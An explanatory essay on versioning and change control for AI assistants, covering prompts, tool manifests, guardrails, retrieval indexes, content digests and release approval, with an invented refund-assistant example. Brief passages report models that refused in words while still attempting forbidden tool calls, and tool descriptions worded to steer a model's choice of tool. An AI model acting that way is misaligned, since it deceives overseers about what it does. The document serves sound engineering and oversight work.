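# Provenance and change control for AI systems: versions, prompts, tools, policies, tests and approvals

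## What an AI system is made of, and what configuration management does

Configuration management is the engineering practice of tracking which versions of which parts make up a product and controlling how those parts change. Engineers use it for both hardware and software. AI systems need it because much of what determines their behavior is not program code. An assistant can start acting differently even if its code has not changed for a month, because someone reworded its instructions, widened a permission or switched it to a newer model.

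Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers on building agents, which are systems that use a large language model (LLM) to choose and carry out actions. They treat the whole agent as the software under development because its programs, configurations and tool interfaces jointly produce its behaviour. They note that changing a prompt, model or interface can affect behaviour the developers had already accepted. A system's behavioural configuration is everything that determines how it behaves once deployed: its model, instructions, tools, policies, retrieval sources, settings and serving software. A configuration item is any part of this configuration that a team versions and controls separately.

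### From a customer's message to a refund

In an invented example, an online shop is running release 17 of its refund assistant. Its staff have proposed release 18, which raises the refund limit and edits one line of the assistant's instructions to match.

| Part | Release 17 (running) | Release 18 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One snapshot, meaning one fixed version, hosted by an outside provider | Same |
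| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions | One line edited |
| Tool manifest | Look up an order; refund up to $50; pass to a human | Refund limit raised to $200; other two tools the same |
| Guardrail policy | Filters and permission checks around the model | Same |
| Retrieval index | Searchable help pages and returns rules | Same |

Suppose a customer writes that a $32 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message goes first to the application, the shop's own program, which assembles the model's input. The application combines the customer's message with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and the tool manifest, which lists the tools the model may call, with each tool's description, inputs and permissions. It also searches the retrieval index for relevant passages, in this case the rule on damaged goods, and adds them to the input.

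*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The application sends OpenAI's server three main fields: instructions, tools and input. The server arranges them into the prompt that the model receives. It sets the order of the first few items and adds a system message, separate from the developers' own instructions, whose content the application's developers do not control. A saved copy of everything the application sent is therefore an incomplete record of the prompt.

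The next step is inference, which means running the model. The server converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens from these, and the server turns the new tokens back into text. The result is either a message for the user or a tool call.

A tool call is a structured request that the model outputs and the application or the provider's servers carry out. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. In the lamp example, the model's first output is a call to look up the order. The application runs the lookup, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The second output is a call to refund $32. The application then applies its guardrail policy, which is the set of rules that software around the model enforces, such as filters and permission checks.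 (A usage policy is the published set of rules on what users may do with a service.) The application checks $32 against the $50 limit, issues the refund, appends the result and calls the model a third time. The third output is an ordinary message about the refund, which the application passes through its output filters and sends to the customer.

Handling that one complaint took three model calls, each with a longer prompt than the last. If the customer writes back, the next prompt includes the earlier messages and tool results again. Bolin explains that Codex resends the full history until the conversation passes a length threshold, then replaces the history with a shorter substitute in later calls.

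Some tools run outside the application. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which the operator's own code executes, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. Codex can also use tools from outside servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Codex does not sandbox these tools, so they must enforce their own guardrails. Bolin adds that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. The refund assistant is simpler because all three of its tools run in the shop's application.

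A customer asks for a $120 refund on a coat. Under release 17, a refund call for that amount fails the permission check, and the case goes to a human. Under release 18, the application pays the refund. The customer's message, the model and the application code are the same in both cases.

### The four activities

*Chapter 6* of SWEBOK, a standard reference guide to software engineering, covers configuration management. It describes a configuration as specific versions of items, combined in a specific way to serve a purpose. A baseline is a version that someone with authority has formally approved and fixed at a point in time. After that, people may change it only through a formal procedure. The natural baseline for an AI system is an approved release manifest, which records the exact versions of all configuration items deployed together. The refund assistant's baseline is the approved manifest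 of release 17.

Configuration management has had a written standard since 1983, when IEEE, the engineers' professional body, issued the first edition of its standard 828 (IEEE, 1983). That edition covered only the plans for configuration management. The 2012 edition extended the standard to the activities themselves (IEEE, 2012), but has been inactive since March 2023. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the broader standard for the software life cycle, dates from 1995. The foreword to its current edition, reproduced in BSI's *Systems and software engineering — Software life cycle processes* (2026), lists configuration management among the processes that edition improves.

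Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, finds the same four activities in both standards and in SWEBOK: identification, change control, status accounting, and verification and audit. (SWEBOK counts planning and release management as activities of their own, but the core is the same.)

Identification comes first because the other three depend on it. A team decides which items to control, gives every version of each one a unique name, and defines its baselines. IEEE (1998), in a later edition of standard 828, required a plan to state the event that creates each baseline, the items in it, the procedures for establishing and changing it, and the authority that must approve changes. The team must also judge how finely to divide the system, because nobody can see what changed if there are too few items, or manage them if there are too many. The shop could treat its tool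 manifest as one item or as three, one for each tool. A version number stays accurate only while people follow the numbering convention, so a team can instead identify each version by a content digest, a fingerprint computed from the item itself.

Under change control, a change goes in only after someone has requested it, someone has evaluated it and someone with authority has approved it. Under the 1998 standard, the request records at least the names and versions of the items where the problem appears, who is asking, the date, the urgency, the need and the change itself. A request for release 18 would therefore name the tool manifest and the system prompt, at the versions they have in release 17. A configuration control board, which may be one person, makes the decision. Once the change is in, a second record links the request to the new versions and gives the dates of verification and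 release and the people responsible for each.

Status accounting means recording, for each item, at least the first approved version, the status of requested changes, and the progress of approved changes. If the shop has approved release 18 but not yet deployed it, staff can check these records and see that the limit is still $50.

Verification and audit compare the records with the actual system. The 1998 standard required at least one audit of an item before its release. SWEBOK describes two formal kinds of audit. A functional audit checks that the item meets its specification, so for release 18 it would check that the assistant refuses a $250 refund. A physical audit checks that the documentation matches what the team built, so the shop would compare the prompt on its server with the one in the manifest. An assistant could pass either audit and fail the other, because it might run the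 approved prompt and still behave badly, or behave well on a prompt that nobody approved.

Quessada-Vial argues that classical configuration management does not transfer directly to agents. It assumed fairly stable artefacts such as source code, libraries and release packages, whereas agents add many kinds of configurable part and some elements that exist only while the system runs. The paper proposes separating the configuration, which people version and govern, from each execution of it. This distinction matters most when something goes wrong. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic's Research feature, in which a lead agent delegates searches to others. Users complained that the feature missed readily available information. The cause could have been poor queries, bad choices of source or failing tools, and even a complete list of versions would not have shown which. The team could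 tell only after it added tracing of production runs.

Part of the difficulty predates agents. The 1998 standard required a plan for software acquired from a supplier, including how the project would process the supplier's changes. A hosted model is acquired software in this sense, but it stays on the supplier's machines, so the customer has no copy to store and compare.

### Where it came from, how it relates, and whether it may go out

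Good records alone are not enough to decide whether release 18 should replace release 17. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, separates three questions. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, such as which provider released the model snapshot or who wrote the new line of the prompt. Traceability concerns how things relate, so that someone can get from the edited line to the change request behind it, or from a requirement to the test that checks it. Justifiability, the only one of the three that can lead to a release being refused, concerns whether the evidence available at the time justified the release. Azarang calls the step being judged a promotion, meaning the move of an AI system from one environment to another, for example from testing to live use.

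Azarang argues that traceability, even when done properly, does not answer the third question, because nothing in the traced record makes the judgement. Azarang accepts that the standards lean towards covering it, and cites one definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing", which is close to asking for a justification. Still, the argument seems right to me, because release 18 can have a complete set of links to its tests even if those tests failed or covered some other version. Someone, or some program, has to compare the records and be able to stop the release. An earlier framework that Azarang cites, Proof-or-Stop, also allows for refusal. Azarang adds a check that runs on records already published, without asking the producers to sign or supply anything extra.

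A promotion is justifiable, on this account, when four conditions hold:

1. Artefact continuity: the exact artefact that the team evaluated is the one it deployed.
2. Behavioural continuity: the full behavioural configuration that the team evaluated is the one now running.
3. Evidence continuity: the evidence for the promotion came from that same configuration and not from a predecessor.
4. Authority continuity: the authorisation covers what the team actually deployed, within the right scope, from someone entitled to give it, and in the right order relative to the evidence.

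Release 18 shows why the first condition is not enough. The application code does not change, so the shop could test release 17, deploy release 18 and still satisfy artefact continuity for the code package. But it would break the second condition, because the limit and the prompt differ from the ones it tested. It would also break the third if it used release 17's test results to justify release 18. A manager's approval of a $50 limit also does not cover a $200 limit.

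The fourth condition is only a formal check on a pair of records, and Azarang says that it does not measure the substance of a review. A manager who approves release 18 without reading the test results can satisfy it, as long as the manager has the authority, the approval names the right release and the order is correct.

Failures of this kind occur even in pipelines that look careful. Azarang's paper opens with a real pipeline that had an evaluation suite and a gate that could block a release. The pipeline authorised a promotion even though the identity field was empty in all fourteen of the build's evidence records. The only identifier left named a runtime slot that two different releases shared, so it could not show which release the evidence described. The cause was a wiring error, which was repaired within the week. None of the pipeline's own checks flagged the error, and an outside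 tool found it by reading the pipeline's published artefacts. A single case does not show how common such errors are.

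## The behavioural configuration: what has to be versioned together

To check that it is running the configuration it tested, a team needs a list of what that configuration contains. Azarang lists seven parts: source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. The inventory here divides them more finely because different people own the parts and change them at different times.

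### The inventory

| Item | Usual owner | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model and fine-tunes | Model provider; the operator's own staff for a fine-tune | The snapshot; for a fine-tune, also the base snapshot, training data and training settings |
| System prompt and instruction files | Product team or developers | The full text of each piece, and the order in which the application joins them |
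| Tool manifest, skills and permissions | Application engineers; outside companies for some MCP servers | Names, descriptions, input formats, order and limits; any scripts inside skills |
| Guardrail policy and classifiers | Security or compliance staff | The rules, classifier versions and thresholds, and whether each rule blocks or only logs |
| Retrieval index | Writers of the documents; engineers who run the search | Document versions, the method of splitting them into passages, and the search settings |
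| Sampling, reasoning-effort and context settings | Application engineers; the provider for defaults | Every value sent, and the default for every value left out |
| Routing | Platform engineers or the provider | The routing rules and, for each run, the model that answered |
| Serving software and numerical precision | The provider, or the operator if it runs its own model | Software version, precision and type of hardware, where known |

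A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A new snapshot of the model can change anything from the assistant's tone to how readily it calls a tool. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, can change behaviour that no instruction mentions. If the shop fine-tuned its model on last year's refund decisions, the assistant might copy one clerk's habit of granting refunds generously.

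The system prompt and the tool manifest both reach the model as text, so a tool's description can steer the model much as an instruction does. Coding agents also load instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which developers keep with the code to explain how the project works. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. Permissions differ from the rest of the manifest because software can enforce them whatever the model outputs.

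The guardrail policy acts on the model's output. It often includes classifiers, which are models that label a text or an action as acceptable or not. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested guardrail rules on six models. They gave the models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and tried to get them to misuse sensitive data. Some runs had no rules, while in others software either logged forbidden tool calls or blocked them. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted a forbidden call. Similarly, a stricter permission check could stop the refund assistant from paying out large sums without making the model request them less often.

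Some of the facts a retrieval index supplies act as instructions. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold the company has already replaced. The agent's model, prompt and tools all work correctly, but the index contains both the old policy and the new one, and the search returns the old one.

Settings change the system's output. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature setting. If the top two tokens' scores are one point apart, the higher-scoring token gets 73% of their combined probability at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Reasoning effort controls how much work the model does before it answers, and context-management settings control what the application drops or condenses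 when a conversation grows long.

Providers control some settings. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *AgentPerturb*. The Kimi service accepted only a temperature of 1, and a guard kept their DeepSeek requests within 128,000 tokens. Their records also lacked a reasoning-effort level for some models. When they compared robustness with general capability, they had to use the best published score for each model family as a stand-in.

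Routing decides which model or server handles a request. It might send easy questions to a cheaper model, or switch to a backup when the main one is overloaded. The serving software, one layer below, runs the model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and everything after that token may differ. Numerical precision has a similar effect. A provider can store weights in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory, but this loses some accuracy. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes faults in this layer.

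Other items never reach the model during a conversation but help decide which configuration goes live:

- the test suite;
- the grader, which is the program, person or model that scores the results;
- the approval rules;
- the usage policy;
- the behaviour specification, a document that states how the assistant should act.

Test suites need versions too, because a score can't be interpreted without knowing which version of the tests produced it. For example, release 17's tests should check that the assistant sends a $120 refund to a human, while release 18's should check that it pays the refund itself.

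Graders can differ just as sharply. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 runs in which a model refused a request in words but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway, though its system prompt stressed safety. A grader that scores only the text would pass all 219 runs, while one that scores the tool calls would fail them all. Their study used the same rules as both guardrail and grader. This makes scoring exact, but editing a rule then changes both what the software blocks and how runs are scored.

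### The argument for one joint version

The argument for giving the whole configuration a single version, on top of the versions of its parts, runs as follows:

1. Each item affects behaviour.
2. The effect of changing one item depends on the versions of the others.
3. The items have different owners, who change them on different schedules.
4. Separate histories therefore cannot show which combination produced a given answer, or whether a test of one combination tells anyone about another.

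Few people would dispute the first premise in general, but small edits are worth recording only if their effects are large enough. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured these effects for prompts and tool descriptions.

Rewording a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. *Read and Ignore* (2026) examines agents given no set task in public-service scenarios such as healthcare and education. One check tested four rewordings of the original prompts on two models in four scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, or 320 runs in total. In the education scenario, the Qwen model's output included a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. The gap between none of ten runs and all ten is far too wide to be chance. However, this is one result picked from many combinations,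 and wording probably affects an agent with no task more than one handling refunds.

Cartagena and Teixeira also changed the prompt's meaning. They tested three endings to the system prompt: no addition, a passage telling the model to check that each action was authorised, and a passage telling it to call tools proactively. The whole study produced 17,420 usable runs. Depending on the ending, the share of runs in which a model attempted no forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Of 18 comparisons between pairs of endings, 16 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A direct instruction should have some effect, so the more useful finding is that the effect was nearly three times as large for one model as for another.

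Changing a tool's description can also change how often a model uses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered a model two tools identical in function and changed only one description. They ran each of 258 test questions with the tools in both orders. When they added a sentence calling one tool the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar ratio. A shorter addition, saying only that the function was maintained, gave the edited tool a 4.8 to 1 advantage with GPT-4.1 but almost none with Qwen.

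The order of the list mattered too. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. A record of the tool manifest that doesn't preserve the order therefore omits something that affects behaviour. An ordinary test might not catch the difference, because GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in about 80% of cases throughout. These results come from 2025 models choosing between duplicates, a choice that is unusually easy to influence. I expect smaller effects in the refund assistant, because its three tools have different jobs.

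Xu and colleagues tested newer models on longer tasks. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across software applications. They made twelve altered versions of each task, each of which removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted an error in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool definitions. Every model did worse on both benchmarks, with average relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. Because these edits were deliberate faults, the averages are of little use for predicting the effect of a careful prompt change.

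The comparison between models is more relevant to versioning. On the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88. On the altered tasks, Pro fell to 80.3 and Flash to 47. A team that switched from Pro to Flash because of its higher score on the unaltered tasks would also have become much more exposed to mistakes in its own procedures and tool definitions, without editing either.

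In the same study, replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered the success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 percentage points, while adding a nonexistent tool lowered it by 4.3 and removing a real one by 5.3. Xu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: a missing tool causes a visible failure, whereas a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message. But the 21.1-point drop comes from 19 task pairs. It is a net loss of about four successes, compared with one for removing a tool, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

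A practical case suggests the same dependence between items. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that published podcast scripts to GitHub through an MCP server. It often picked the wrong tool or guessed the wrong inputs. The team rewrote its instructions repeatedly, but the failures kept coming back until the team replaced the server's many tools with a single function for the same task. The guide gives no failure rates, so this evidence is anecdotal.

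However, sensitivity depends partly on how the prompt is written, so a team can reduce it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) draws on 132,000 systematic prompt variants and finds that prompts that perform well also tend to vary less in their results. Precise technical terms and explicit instructions were most associated with stability, and a tool that rewrote prompts along these lines reduced the variation in performance by up to 40.7% on coding tasks. A team still has to know which prompt it was running to tell whether it has reduced sensitivity.

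### How developers change prompts and instruction files

The premise about owners and schedules needs a different kind of evidence. Companies rarely publish the histories of their system prompts, but open-source projects keep prompts and agent instruction files in public repositories, where researchers can study every change.

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), the earliest large study, covers practice up to August 2024 and draws on 1,262 prompt changes from 243 repositories. Only 21.9% of the commit messages for these changes mentioned the prompt, and about 70% of those were as vague as "Update prompts". Developers made 59.7% of the changes while working on new features. Edits sometimes left a prompt contradicting itself. For example, one developer told a model to write code in chunks of 150 lines but left a later line asking for the next 400. The researchers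 also tried to rerun prompts from before and after documented changes, but only 7 of the 101 projects they examined had test cases or example inputs good enough for this.

Developers often revise the instruction files they write for coding agents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 files for three coding agents and reports that between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Edits were typically one to three days apart. In a sample of 100 later edits, 92 changed the instructions themselves rather than just the formatting. Developers mostly added text and seldom deleted any. A month earlier, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) had reported that half of the 155 AGENTS.md files it covered had never changed.

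*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) has since surveyed 22,854 popular and active repositories. About a quarter (26.3%) had agent instructions, and 81.8% of these sets of instructions had changed since they were created. Part of the rise since 2025 may reflect older files and busier projects. Most directives (74.0%) give no reason, so a later maintainer has to guess whether a rule still serves a purpose.

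Ownership of agent instruction files can be unclear because AI coding tools and other software also change them. In Zarzycki's data, 24.5% of the commits that touched these files carried a mark left by an AI coding tool, and such marks capture only part of the work done with AI. The development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, had inserted its own block of instructions in 44 repositories. A developer who updates a framework may therefore change an agent's instructions without meaning to.

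Instruction files also depend on the code they describe. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared the two in 3,346 projects. It estimates that 2.2% of the file and folder paths in the instructions were wrong, against 3.5% in the projects' README files. When a code change made a path out of date, developers corrected it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit. Being able to update both in one commit is a practical benefit of keeping them in the same version history.

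Rules about which part of a program may use which other part fared worse. Of 184 such rules, 33 were false when they were written, usually because existing code broke them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. A coding agent that loads a file containing one of these false rules gets an instruction that contradicts the code. To explain what the agent then does, an investigator needs to know which versions of both the file and the code it was using.

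### Why separate histories fall short

Suppose a customer complains about an answer the refund assistant gave on 3 March. The prompt's history shows an edit on 2 March. Someone changed the tool manifest on the morning of the 3rd, a nightly job rebuilt the help pages, and the provider updated its serving software on a day it did not announce. Each of the four could have been in its old or new version when the customer wrote, giving sixteen possible combinations. Even if all four histories are perfect, the shop does not know which combination produced the answer.

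Timestamps narrow the list but often cannot reduce it to one. A change goes live some time after someone saves it, and different servers may pick it up at different times. Teams also sometimes run two versions at once on purpose. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic's Research team kept old and new versions running side by side during updates so that agents midway through a task could finish.

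A joint version solves this by giving the combination its own name. It is a short list that points to the versions of the parts. When one part changes, the new list updates that entry and repeats the others. A team may have many releases, since even correcting a typo in the prompt creates a new release of the whole system, but each one takes little work to record. Testing and human review take much more work, and a team can record a change without repeating all of the testing and review.

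A team needs to record only the combinations of versions it runs. Eight items with five versions each can combine in 390,625 ways, which is too many to record or test. But if each item starts at one version and changes four times, and every change goes out separately, there are only 33 releases to record, the first one and one for each of the 32 changes. Experiments on live traffic add more combinations. Three independent experiments with two options each put eight configurations into use at the same time, so the record of each run has to include the options that applied to it.

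Some tools version the whole configuration together, but how common they are depends on the definition. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 27 model-serving and agent platforms and found that 16 gave the whole configuration a fixed version number by default. Quessada-Vial compared five platforms for monitoring and managing LLM applications and found that all five versioned prompts, but none offered a fixed baseline of the full configuration as a main feature. The samples and criteria differ, and Quessada-Vial is proposing a system to fill that gap, which may have made the criteria stricter. Both results are consistent with prompt versioning being common and full-configuration versioning being at an early stage.

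A joint version also allows some details to differ between environments. The shop's test environment, for example, should connect to a fake payment account and its live environment to a real one. Azarang therefore blocks a release when the code, instructions, tool interfaces, model or guardrail policy do not match, but only reports differences in fields such as the environment's label. A strict comparison of every field would raise a false alarm at every release.

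According to Azarang, none of this machinery is worth having when the model version is fixed, the prompts sit in the code, the tools do not change and the system retrieves nothing while it runs. No part can then change independently of the code, so the code's version identifies the whole configuration. A script that sorts support emails into five folders with a downloaded model could meet these conditions. The argument above does not apply to such a system, because it assumes that the parts change on separate schedules.

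Hosted models rarely fit this case completely. A snapshot name can fix the weights, but the provider can still change the software that serves them. Following good engineering advice can also move a system away from the simple case. Bandara and colleagues recommend keeping prompts outside the code, which lets people edit a prompt without touching the program. The program's version then no longer covers the prompt.

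### What belongs in a release and what in a run

A release cannot include everything that affects an answer, because some of it, such as the customer's message, cannot be approved in advance. Under Quessada-Vial's split between configuration and execution, a change to the approved content creates a new version, but a change in the state of a running system does not. As a practical test, an item belongs in the release manifest if someone could have decided on it before the run began, for every user it would affect. An item that arises from one person's case or from the run itself belongs in the run manifest, which ties one execution to its release, inputs, tool results and decisions.

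Splitting the records this way also saves space, because each run can point to its configuration instead of storing a copy. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) matches 10,763 commits by coding agents in 307 repositories to the exact instructions available when each agent did the work. This took only 676 distinct versions of the instruction files, about one for every sixteen commits. The match was possible because the files are stored in the same repositories as the commits. The hosted models and their settings are not in those repositories, so instruction files alone cannot give the whole configuration.

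Four cases fall across the line:

| Case | In the release | In the record of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Rules for keeping, cutting and condensing it | The history the model received, including any condensed version |
| User memory | Rules for what the assistant may store and when it may use it; any memory shared by all users | The entries used in that run |
| Index updated hourly | Approved sources, search settings and documents that set policy | The state of the index and the passages returned |
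| Prompt assembled during the run | The template, every optional passage and the code that joins them | The values filled in and the final text |

Conversation history can carry the effects of one release into the next, even though it looks like pure run-time state. If a customer starts a conversation under release 17, the assistant may say that it can refund at most $50. If the customer returns after release 18 goes live, the prompt still contains that statement, along with a new instruction that sets the limit at $200. If the assistant then refuses a refund that the new limit allows, the cause might be found in a saved history but not in the manifest for release 18.

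The agent is unlikely to point out a conflict like this. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, spread across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered inputs after succeeding at the same task with the original ones. In 27 runs, the model's reasoning never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it did not raise the possibility that someone had altered the inputs in any of the 30. In 13 runs, the model carried a false value through to its answer. The researchers selected these failures, so the runs do not show how often an agent catches such errors, but they do show why an investigator needs a copy of what the model received.

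User memory holds facts that an assistant keeps between conversations, such as a customer's preference for store credit. A fact about one customer belongs in the run, because a change in one person's preference shouldn't require a new release of the refund assistant. But if the assistant stores a lesson from one case, such as "approve refunds for broken lamps without a photo", and applies it to everyone, that entry works like a line in the system prompt, and the shop should put it through the same approval.

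An index updated every hour changes 8,760 times a year, far too often for a person to approve each version. The shop can approve the sources and the update process, then let contents such as current stock levels change freely. But the page that sets the time limit for returns is effectively an instruction, so a change to it needs the same review as a change to the prompt.

Recording which version of the index was live may not be enough. Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 queries against a collection of 1,060 synthetic documents. A common type of approximate search, which looks for passages with similar meaning and takes shortcuts to save time, returned different sets of documents on 80% of the queries. The average overlap between repeated searches, measured as the documents in both sets divided by the documents in either, was 0.61. Keyword search returned the same documents every time. When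 a system uses approximate search, the run manifest therefore has to list the passages the model received.

The proposed system saves checkpoints of the whole collection, logs the version of every document an agent uses, and allows agents to use only approved and current documents. In a test with 30 questions and outdated documents planted in the collection, that restriction produced acceptable answers 97% of the time, against 90% to 93% for keyword search. The difference is only one or two questions, so the system's records are a stronger reason to use it than its better answers.

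A prompt assembled at run time combines text that people wrote in advance with values that appear only during the run, such as the customer's name, the date or the result of a database search. Tafreshipour and colleagues found such prompts difficult to reconstruct from the code alone because it lacks those values. The final text alone shows what the application sent, but not which template or rule put each sentence there. The shop needs both the code and the final text to correct the source of a bad sentence.

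## Identity: version names and content digests

Each entry in a release manifest has to identify one version of one item. It can use a version name, which is a label such as "refund prompt v12", or a content digest, which is computed from the item's contents. Anyone with a copy of the item can recompute the digest and check whether it matches the one in the manifest.

Version names can be wrong because nothing forces them to change when the content does. A developer can correct a line in v12 and forget to rename it v13, leaving two different prompts with the same name. In the pipeline that left fourteen identity fields empty, Azarang also found a manifest in which every digest was correct but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Model names have the same problem. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), which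 Azarang cites, examined the largest public collection of models and found that for 40.87% of changes to model weights, neither the name nor the documentation reflected the change.

Digests have different weaknesses. Nobody can tell from two digests which version is newer or how the versions differ, and nobody can rebuild a lost prompt from its digest. A digest also changes when an edit makes no practical difference. It therefore makes sense to keep a name for people to use, a digest for software to compare, and a stored copy of the item.

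### How to compute a digest

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same input always gives the same digest, and a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

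There are more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share one, but this is very unlikely to happen by accident. If a company hashes n different items, the chance that any two have the same SHA-256 digest is about n²/2²⁵⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁶⁰ for a billion items. Deliberate collisions are a more realistic worry. Researchers have constructed pairs of files with the same digest under two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so an attacker could get one file approved and then swap in the other. Both functions are still in use. Azarang notes that Jenkins, a tool for building and releasing software, offers MD5 fingerprints, and that its competitor Buildkite always records SHA-1 but adds SHA-256 only in some versions.

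A hash function works on bytes, and the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of bytes. Windows programs often end each line with two characters where Linux programs use one. The letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. Two copies of a prompt can therefore look identical on screen and have different digests. JSON, the text format that applications normally use to describe tools, adds more variation, because the spacing and the order of named fields carry no meaning. These two lines describe the same limit:

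`{"tool":"refund","limit":200}`

`{"limit": 200, "tool": "refund"}`

To avoid false alarms, a team puts each item into a standard form before hashing it. For plain text, this means standardizing the character encoding, the line endings and the way accented letters are stored. For JSON, RFC 8785 sorts the named fields, removes the spaces between them and writes numbers in a single format. It keeps lists in their original order, which suits a tool manifest because Faghih and colleagues found that the order of the tools affected which one a model chose.

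A standard form can also hide differences that matter. Suppose the shop strips blank lines from the system prompt before hashing it, but its application sends the prompt with the blank lines included. Two prompts that differ only in blank lines could then reach the model as different tokens but have the same digest. The shop can prevent this by sending the provider the standard form, so that the digest covers the text it sends.

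### The manifests of releases 17 and 18

A team can give a release manifest a single digest by hashing each item, listing the results beside the items' names, putting the list into standard form and hashing the list. Changing one character of the prompt changes the prompt's digest, and therefore the list and the manifest's digest.

The digests below are invented, and shortened to six characters.

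| Entry | Release 17 | Release 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | c41a90 | c41a90 |
| Model | Snapshot name, no digest | Same snapshot name |
| System prompt | 8f2b61 | **3d9e07** |
| Tool manifest | 51c7ae | **e06b42** |
| Guardrail policy | a9d310 | a9d310 |
| Retrieval sources, search settings and policy documents | 60fe2b | 60fe2b |
| Model settings and routing rules | 2c85d4 | 2c85d4 |
| Whole manifest | 7be4f2 | **19ac5d** |

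A program that compares the two manifests finds two changed items and can show a reviewer the old and new text of each. The testers, the manager who approves the release and the software that deploys it can all refer to release 18 as 19ac5d.

The guardrail policy has the same digest in both releases, but it now allows a $120 refund. It blocks any refund above the limit in the tool manifest, so its effect changed when the limit did. A security team that monitored only the policy file would see no change. The digest of the whole manifest does change, which gives the team a reason to investigate.

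Some information has to stay out of the manifest, including the manifest's own digest. If the manifest contained the label "release 18", renaming the release would change the digest even though the assistant was the same. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a proposed method for managing companies' agents, puts test scores in the release manifest along with the prompts, model names and tool definitions. If the digest covered those scores, nobody could compute it until the tests had finished, so testers couldn't use it in the results to identify what they had tested. The shop can avoid this problem by keeping scores and approvals in separate records that refer to the digest.

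### Fields that must match and fields meant to differ

The manifest's digest cannot cover fields that are meant to differ between test and production, such as the payment account. Azarang requires the code, instructions, tool interfaces, model and guardrail policy to match, along with the set of outside packages the code depends on, the software library versions, the model's location and the tenant (the customer account the system serves). The environment's label, its configuration file and any setting that exists to vary between environments may differ. The shop would compute its digest only from the fields that must match, and list the others separately.

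One digest covers the whole configuration file, so it doesn't show which setting differs. If the shop kept both the payment account and the refund limit there, the file would differ between test and production because of the account, and a check that tolerated the difference would also accept a production limit of $2,000. Any setting that affects behaviour therefore needs its own entry. The refund assistant avoids the problem because its limit is in the tool manifest, which has to match.

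The division also has to exist before anyone compares the environments. Otherwise, staff in a hurry to release could decide that an awkward mismatch was intended.

### Snapshots and aliases

The shop's manifest identifies the model only by name, so the entry's usefulness depends on what the provider means by that name. A snapshot stays fixed, but an alias is a name that the provider can later point at a different version. At OpenAI, for example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot and gpt-5 is an alias.

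Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the history of deepseek-chat, a name that customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek have used since May 2024. The name stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. For a time, DeepSeek also kept a second name, deepseek-coder, so that older software would continue to work. It upgraded the model behind both names to V2.5.

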